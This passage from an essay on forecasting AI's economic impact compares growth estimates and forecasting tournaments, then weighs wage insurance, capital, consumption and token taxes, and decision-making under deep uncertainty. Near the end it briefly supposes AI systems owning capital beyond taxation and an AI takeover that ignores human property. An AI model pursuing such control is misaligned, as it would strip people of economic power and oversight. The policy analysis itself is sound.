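
Cunningham's collection shows how much confusion comes from omitting a forecast's conditions. It lists estimates of AI's yearly effect on growth in one column, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to GATE's 30. But Korinek and Suh's 18 points assume that machines can do everything within 20 years, and Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, told Cunningham's readers that its figure was not his own forecast and that he thinks such growth is further away. Comparing these figures with a bank's prediction mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts.

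The low forecasts are also less independent than they look. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, uses Acemoglu's formula with his figures for exposure, adoption and cost savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's 0.15 points also relies on his estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating. Agreement among several institutions adds little evidence if they took their main inputs from the same source.

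### Why the arguments persuade so few people

*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. Participants then read each other's reasons and could win prizes for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median was still 25 percent.

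The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge.

The Asterisk essayist, a sceptic about explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, and that people's forecasts rest on a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. The essay's example is a model that Jones and Tonetti calibrated in two ways, once to the history of automation in the whole private business sector and once to the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Under some assumptions growth passes 20 percent and keeps rising without limit, and under others it stays ordinary, so people who already expect either outcome can find support for it in the model.

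Economic models can still narrow a disagreement, but only when people argue about the same inputs, as in the comparison between Acemoglu's inputs and those of Aghion and Bunel. Explosive growth depends on inputs nobody has measured. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy warned that the further you take a model from the setting it was designed for, the less sure you can be that its simplifications are harmless. Tamay Besiroglu, later one of GATE's developers, replied that growth has accelerated before, after the invention of farming and again with industry. Both are right, but we can't infer from either point how large the next change will be.

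The institute has scored the questions from the 2022 tournament that came due by 2025. Superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. AI experts were closer on AI progress, but that doesn't show they will be closer on economic growth.

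### What productivity data can decide

Acemoglu's estimate is one of the few that can already be compared with data. He predicted that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel predicted 0.68. Labour productivity (output per hour) normally rises by about one and a half times as much as TFP, so the forecasts imply roughly 0.1 and 1.0 points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

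The American Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. What this says about AI depends on how fast productivity would have grown otherwise:

| Growth without AI | AI's implied contribution | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.1 points | Acemoglu |
| 1.5% | 0.6 points | Halfway between |
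| 1.1% | 1.0 points | Aghion and Bunel |

Several forecasters use the Congressional Budget Office's long-run projection of 1.5 percent as a baseline, but nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

Productivity growth also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose it typically strays from its trend by one point. If we knew the trend, we would need about five years of data to distinguish an AI effect of 0.1 points a year from one of 1.0 with reasonable confidence. If we had to estimate the trend from an equal number of years before AI, we would need about ten, and by then the period Acemoglu's forecast covers will have ended.

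Data would settle some disputes much faster, since growth of 15 percent would be unmistakable in a single year. But in Korinek and colleagues' model, nearly all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027. They note that AI's small effect on the labour market so far is equally consistent with its effects staying small and with the start of an extreme scenario. The data to late 2026 therefore rule out only forecasts of a boom by that date.

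A few years of faster growth also won't show how long it will last. That depends on whether AI is more like the light bulb or the dynamo, which Baily and colleagues use as examples of inventions that raise growth temporarily and lastingly. An invention that raised output per hour by 10 percent over a decade and then stopped would look the same during that decade as one that permanently added a percentage point to annual growth.

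People who agree on the data can therefore still disagree about the forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America's economists put AI's effect so far at 0.1 percent but expected it to eventually become up to ten times larger. In October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found no sign that AI was raising productivity growth and no financial payoff outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Both assessments are compatible with Acemoglu's number and with a boom that starts in 2028.

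The inputs to Acemoglu's formula are easier to check than its result. He assumed that within ten years firms would use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's work. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he still saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. But a month earlier, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), he had said that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade.

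Acemoglu's 10 percent refers to jobs and his earlier 4.6 percent to tasks, so he hasn't necessarily contradicted himself. But if AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on the affected work, as he first assumed, putting 10 percent into his formula in place of 4.6 gives a TFP gain of 1.4 percent over ten years. If AI replaced the workers completely at negligible cost, the gain would be about 5.4 percent, close to Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent. His current view of jobs is in tension with his estimate of "no more than" 0.66 percent, whatever the productivity figures show.

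### Whether economists' doubts have eased

Head Topics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial*, an unsigned account in Spanish of a conference at Brown University, says that scepticism among economists had fallen drastically within months, and that most economists who study AI systematically now consider exponential growth a feasible scenario.

"Exponential" must mean something like "explosive" here, since ordinary growth of 2 percent a year is also exponential. Calling explosive growth feasible is also a much weaker claim than expecting it. The article's figures are quite cautious. In the moderate simulations that the Stanford economist Chad Jones presented, American growth rises from 2.1 percent in 2020 to 3.2 percent in 2050 and 4.8 percent in 2075. Output per person in 2050 is only 15 percent above its present trend, and growth becomes explosive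 around 2150. The 3.2 percent for 2050 is below the 3.5 percent that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast under rapid AI progress.

Better evidence comes from a second panel that Karger and colleagues compared with their own. Its members, who answered in February 2026, gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the main survey's participants did, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

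Economists seem more worried about jobs than they were. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of The New York Times, who wrote that most economists still see little evidence of disruption but have begun to take the possibility seriously. Axios reported that by mid-July nearly 2,000 people had signed the statement, up from an initial 200. However, the signatories include technologists and historians, and signing doesn't commit them to a growth rate.

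Many people still doubt that AI will bring rapid growth. The economics blog Conversable Economist (August 2026) argued that AI's effects will stay modest for at least a decade or two. It gave the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Even if software became free, everything else would be as expensive as before, and output would rise by only about 4 percent, given an elasticity of substitution of ½. The example assumes that AI makes only software cheaper, which believers in rapid growth dispute.

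*From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 column from Oxford in The Korea Times, calls the forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth "an illusion, if not a delusion". The columnist calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20 percent. Over ten years, that would add about 1.8 points to annual growth and nearly double the American rate.

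## Which approach serves policy

Governments must make decisions about AI before forecasters agree, and some of those decisions need much less forecasting than others. A labour ministry may want to know what one measure would do in today's economy. A treasury may want a plan that works tolerably in several possible futures. A parliament may have to judge a step that would be hard to reverse, such as giving AI systems the right to own property, which Assadi proposes.

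A conditional result is often enough for the labour ministry, because a government that relies on a wrong model can notice and stop. Suppose a model predicts that a measure will bring benefits of $10 billion a year for 30 years, but the measure loses $20 billion a year if one of the model's scope conditions fails. If the government can spot the failure and repeal the measure after a year, it risks $20 billion to gain $300 billion, so the measure is worth trying if the model has more than about a 6 percent chance of being right. If the measure can't be repealed, the government risks $600 billion for the same gain, and the model needs more than about a 67 percent chance of being right. An adviser on the permanent step therefore needs to know how likely the conditions are to hold, which a narrow model doesn't estimate.

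### Insuring workers who lose their jobs

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The United States has offered it to workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign competition. The government paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

A small model covers most of what a ministry needs to know. Take a worker who earned $60,000, can now earn $40,000, and draws $400 a week in unemployment benefit while looking for a job. If the worker would pay a quarter of the new wage in tax, the government gains about $590 for each week sooner the worker is re-employed. The insurance pays for itself if it gets the worker back into a job at least 17 weeks sooner.

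Programme records, unlike the model, can show how much sooner people actually go back to work. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared American workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the economists estimated that the programme paid for itself.

Using this result doesn't require a view on who will own the world's capital in 2100. The result assumes, though, that displaced workers can find other jobs. If wages collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, many people would find no job to insure. But the ministry would see claims dwindle while unemployment rose, and could spend the money on something else.

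Whether retraining is worth its cost depends a little more on the future. If a course costs $9,000 and raises pay by $3,000 a year, the trainee needs three years to recover the cost, and machines may be able to do the new job before then. A trial that admits applicants by lottery can measure the rise in pay, but not how long it will last. Retraining may fail altogether if AI automates office work quickly, because comparable new jobs may not appear, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers.

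### What a worldwide capital tax would do on paper

Trammell and Patel propose a much larger step, a progressive worldwide tax on capital. A local model can estimate how the tax would affect revenue, investment and inequality once machines do all the work.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that machines produce output worth 30 percent of their value each year, lose 5 percent of that value to wear, and belong to owners who reinvest two-thirds of what they receive. The government taxes the owners at a flat rate and divides the proceeds equally among everybody, and people spend the payments. Output starts at 100, and ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.95.

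| Tax | Yearly growth | Output after 20 years | Payments now | Payments after 20 years | Gini of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1,637 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 25% of owners' income | 10% | 673 | 25 | 168 | 0.48 |
| 50% of owners' income | 5% | 265 | 50 | 133 | 0.24 |
| Half of owners' spending | 15% | 1,637 | 17 | 273 | 0.48 |

The 50 percent tax pays people more than the 25 percent tax for the first 15 years and less after that. As Trammell and Patel acknowledge, taxing capital slows growth more in such an economy than it does today, because only machines make output grow there. The tax would not slow growth if people reinvested two-thirds of their payments, as the owners do.

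A tax on spending does better in the model because it does not discourage investment. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would cause no inefficiency in an economy driven by capital. They still want to tax capital, because under a flat consumption tax ownership, and with it power, would keep concentrating. The rich might also put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

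All of this assumes full automation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares taxes across several futures, which is more useful to a treasury that doesn't know which one it faces. It uses a simplified version of the hardware and software model described earlier. In this version, AI software earns almost nothing in the long run because it is never the scarce input. Workers and the owners of physical capital share the income if some essential tasks still need people, and the owners receive nearly all of it if none do.

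The next table shows what a 20 percent tax on each kind of income would raise, as a percentage of national income. It uses a labour share of 60 percent for the case where AI is a tool. The shares for the transition are invented, with 45 percent of income going to labour, 40 percent to capital and 15 percent to AI services. In the last column, AI systems own nine-tenths of the capital and the government can't tax them.

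| Taxed income | AI stays a tool | Transition | Full automation | Full automation, AI systems own most capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical capital | 8 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| AI services | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The token tax, in the bottom row, charges for the chunks of text that AI models process. It raises money while AI companies are earning a large share of income, which is when politicians are most likely to consider it, but it raises very little in the long run. Growiec and colleagues rank it last for reducing inequality.

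They also compare ways of paying the money out. A fixed basic income soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy. At 15 percent annual growth, its share of national income falls to a quarter of the original in ten years. The government could tie the payment to capital income, but capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that. Under universal basic capital, everybody receives an unsellable stake in the capital stock, and their income grows with it automatically.

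Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's preferences and market structure unspecified, so they can rank taxes in each future but don't estimate revenue. A treasury would still need a quantitative model to choose a rate.

### Who would collect it, and from whom

The tables rest on the assumption that the tax can be collected. Trammell and Patel acknowledge how hard this would be. They imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with the lower tax. If the investor's capital grows by 5 percent a year, the lower-tax country has twice as much of it as the other after about eight years. If the capital doubles every year, this takes seven months. If machines lose 30 percent of their value annually, as graphics chips may, it takes only one year even at 5 percent growth, because the replacements also go to the lower-tax country.

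A country's output depends on its workers today, so tax havens have small economies and larger countries can easily punish them. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, including international waters and space. A haven might then attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make treaties easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous.

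A consumption tax does best in the first table only because people there own everything. It no longer works if AI systems or trusts own much of the capital, since an AI-run foundation that reinvests everything has no consumption to tax. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues survey, recommend consumption taxes for the transition but would tax capital directly once AI absorbs a lot of output for purposes other than human consumption.

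If AI systems own capital, the usual statistics can also become misleading. Suppose everyone earns $10,000 in wages, and capital income averages $90,000 per person with a Gini coefficient of 0.9. The Gini for total income is then 0.81. If AI systems take over nine-tenths of the capital, people's average capital income falls to $9,000 and the Gini for their total income falls to 0.43, about the current US level. A minister could report that inequality had nearly halved, although average income had fallen by 81 percent. Growiec and colleagues point out that income going to AI systems affects inequality within a country in the same way as income going to foreigners.

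If governments need people less, they may also stop wanting to collect the tax for people's benefit. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they are necessary for production or because they can destroy things, and that AI may give many more people destructive power, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They think a society could, with some imagination, preserve enough of this power for ordinary people to keep a say in the laws. This protection would be weak, because a government with AI surveillance would have a strong reason to take that power away. Most people also wouldn't want their pensions to depend on the threat of an epidemic.

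Their other, stronger point is that while democracy lasts, redistribution should be easier than it is now, because the state would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

These considerations don't change the figures in the tables, but they change the advice. Countries would do better to negotiate a treaty while havens are small and governments still depend on workers. The law should cover all capital, including capital owned by trusts and AI systems. The wider analysis also considers which parts of the proposal governments could reverse. They can change the tax rate every year, but a worldwide authority with the power to tax all capital would be much harder to dismantle if the wrong people gained control of it. The model of revenue and growth leaves out that risk.

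### Choosing without an agreed forecast

Planners have methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts don't know or can't agree on how the main forces are related, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Forecasters of transformative AI disagree about all three.

The simplest method is scenario planning, in which planners describe a few plausible futures without attaching probabilities and ask how each policy would fare in each one. Growiec and colleagues do roughly this. The method gets people to consider futures they find unlikely or unpleasant, but a handful of scenarios can easily omit the combination of circumstances that would make a plan fail.

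Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed, uses a computer to search for the combinations of conditions under which a policy fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as suited to decisions about futures that are hard to predict. Analysts simulate each policy under discussion in thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, revise the policies to deal with it, and run the simulations again. They often judge a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy available for that future.

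In an early study, Lempert and David Robalino compared a carbon tax with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. They generated 1,611 futures, all of which matched fifty years of economic history and then diverged widely. The tax alone did better only where climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and then only slightly. Elsewhere the combination did better, often by a lot. Someone unsure about the climate could therefore choose the combination without settling on a forecast.

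The same reasoning applies to the capital tax. The costs below are invented, and measure how much worse each plan is than the best one for that future:

| Plan | AI changes little | Machines take over most work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Levy a high tax now | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Register owners, sign treaties, keep the rate low for now | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The third plan has the lowest expected cost for anyone who thinks the chance of machines taking over most work is between 11 and 60 percent, so an economist who says 14 percent and an engineer who says 50 percent can support the same law.

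The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. The plan to prepare and wait assumes that a later government will raise the rate when needed. If the analysts add a future in which governments no longer care about people's incomes, that plan does about as badly as doing nothing, and giving people capital now looks much better. Economic models can estimate the costs in each future, but choosing which futures to include requires looking beyond economics.

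### Waiting for a signal

A government could also commit to acting when it observes certain changes. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the signal to the kind of policy. Governments should respond to dangerous capabilities as soon as a developer demonstrates them, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anybody sells it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Policies for workers can respond to lost jobs and falling wages, which statisticians can measure.

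One proposal for wider planning is to rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete several-week software projects unaided, or once it does more than half of AI research. Under this proposal, the response would not be automatic. When AI passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that experts had expected to last for years, policy hardly changed, partly because people argued each time about what the result meant.

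Signals from the labour market may come too late. In Korinek and Suh's example, labour still received 78 percent of income when wages peaked, so a law triggered when that share fell to 50 percent would have taken effect after wages began to collapse. Sarma and colleagues note that expanding unemployment insurance or building up retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to set up these systems before the signal arrives. A reasonable compromise is to prepare when AI reaches a certain level of ability, which costs little if the forecast is wrong, and to start paying when wages or jobs fall.

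They also ask forecasters to say how an outcome would change if the government acted differently. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a particular law would make it less likely. This is a good argument for conditional forecasts, and for narrow models, which can be used to answer such questions as long as their conditions hold.

### The trouble with exact numbers

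Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. One example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost. In 2010 the office and Congress's tax committee estimated that President Obama's health reform and a companion law would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and they gave no range. In 2017 the office said its estimate for a partial repeal was uncertain, but still gave a single figure of $337 billion. Manski would like it to publish a low and a high estimate for each law.

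Charles Manski has heard for decades why analysts don't report ranges. When he presented methods that produce them at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single number. In 2010, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office told him that Congress would be very displeased if the office reported uncertainty in its estimates.

Manski argues that planners who accept untenable assumptions choose what would be best if those assumptions were true, which may be a poor choice in the actual world. They also fail to see why they should fund more research or diversify across policies. He recommends starting with assumptions weak enough for nearly everybody to accept, reporting the range of results they allow, and then showing how much each stronger assumption narrows that range.

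A treasury that hopes growth from AI will pay off its debts could use the productivity forecasts to estimate the extra revenue. Aghion and Bunel's published inputs give between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. If GDP rises in step, a $30 trillion economy is between 0.7 and 13 percent larger after ten years. A government that collects a quarter of GDP would then receive between $50 billion and $1 trillion more a year. Aghion and Bunel's preferred estimate gives about $525 billion, but a budget that showed only that figure would make the forecast look much more certain than it is.

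Manski's warning also applies to Acemoglu's estimate of "no more than" 0.66 percent, and equally to political forecasts of disempowerment when their proponents don't say how unsure they are. Sarma and colleagues rate economic impact forecasts among the least reliable signals about AI, well below trends in computing power.

### Whether breadth leaves anything to act on

An official who asks about a capital tax and gets an analysis covering factories in orbit, AI foundations and the motives of future governments may reasonably prefer an economist's single number. Manski takes this preference seriously. Working from one assumed future takes less effort, and a shared figure can help people coordinate. Both parties use the Congressional Budget Office's estimates, and debate would probably be worse if each side brought its own. But Manski argues that simplifying leads to bad decisions if the assumed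 future isn't credible. He also worries that an agreement to take the estimates at face value could collapse once some group points out how fragile they are.

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands to fight Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the war using the combat simulations they built. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that the simulations could still have helped the British decide which forces to send. Argentine missiles proved unexpectedly effective and sank a ship, and planners who had tested the fleet against many possible battles might have prepared for that without predicting it. The paper adds that advice based on predictions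 can undermine trust when surprises are certain.

Broad analysis is also more manageable than it looks, because a consideration matters to a decision only if it affects some options differently from others. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI takes over and ignores human property, then set it aside. That is reasonable when choosing between a capital tax and a token tax, since neither would survive a takeover, but not when deciding whether to speed up AI development to collect more tax. Similarly, an official doesn't have to predict whether AI systems will own capital. It is enough to know that a tax on spending fails if they do, and that a tax on all capital, whoever owns it, works in both cases but slows growth somewhat.

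Sarma and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of preparing for everything. Any precaution looks justified when weighed against a catastrophe, but badly designed rules favour large companies over small ones and can block defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions such rules prevent.

The objection still largely holds for steps that can't be undone, where a decision depends on how likely each future is. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI's timing and risk, so broader analysis won't give a parliament an agreed probability. The parliament may do better to change the step itself, for example by having a worldwide tax authority expire after five years unless its members renew it. With the figures at the start of this section, the decision would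 then require a 25 percent chance of being right instead of 67 percent, provided that whoever runs the authority by then lets it expire.
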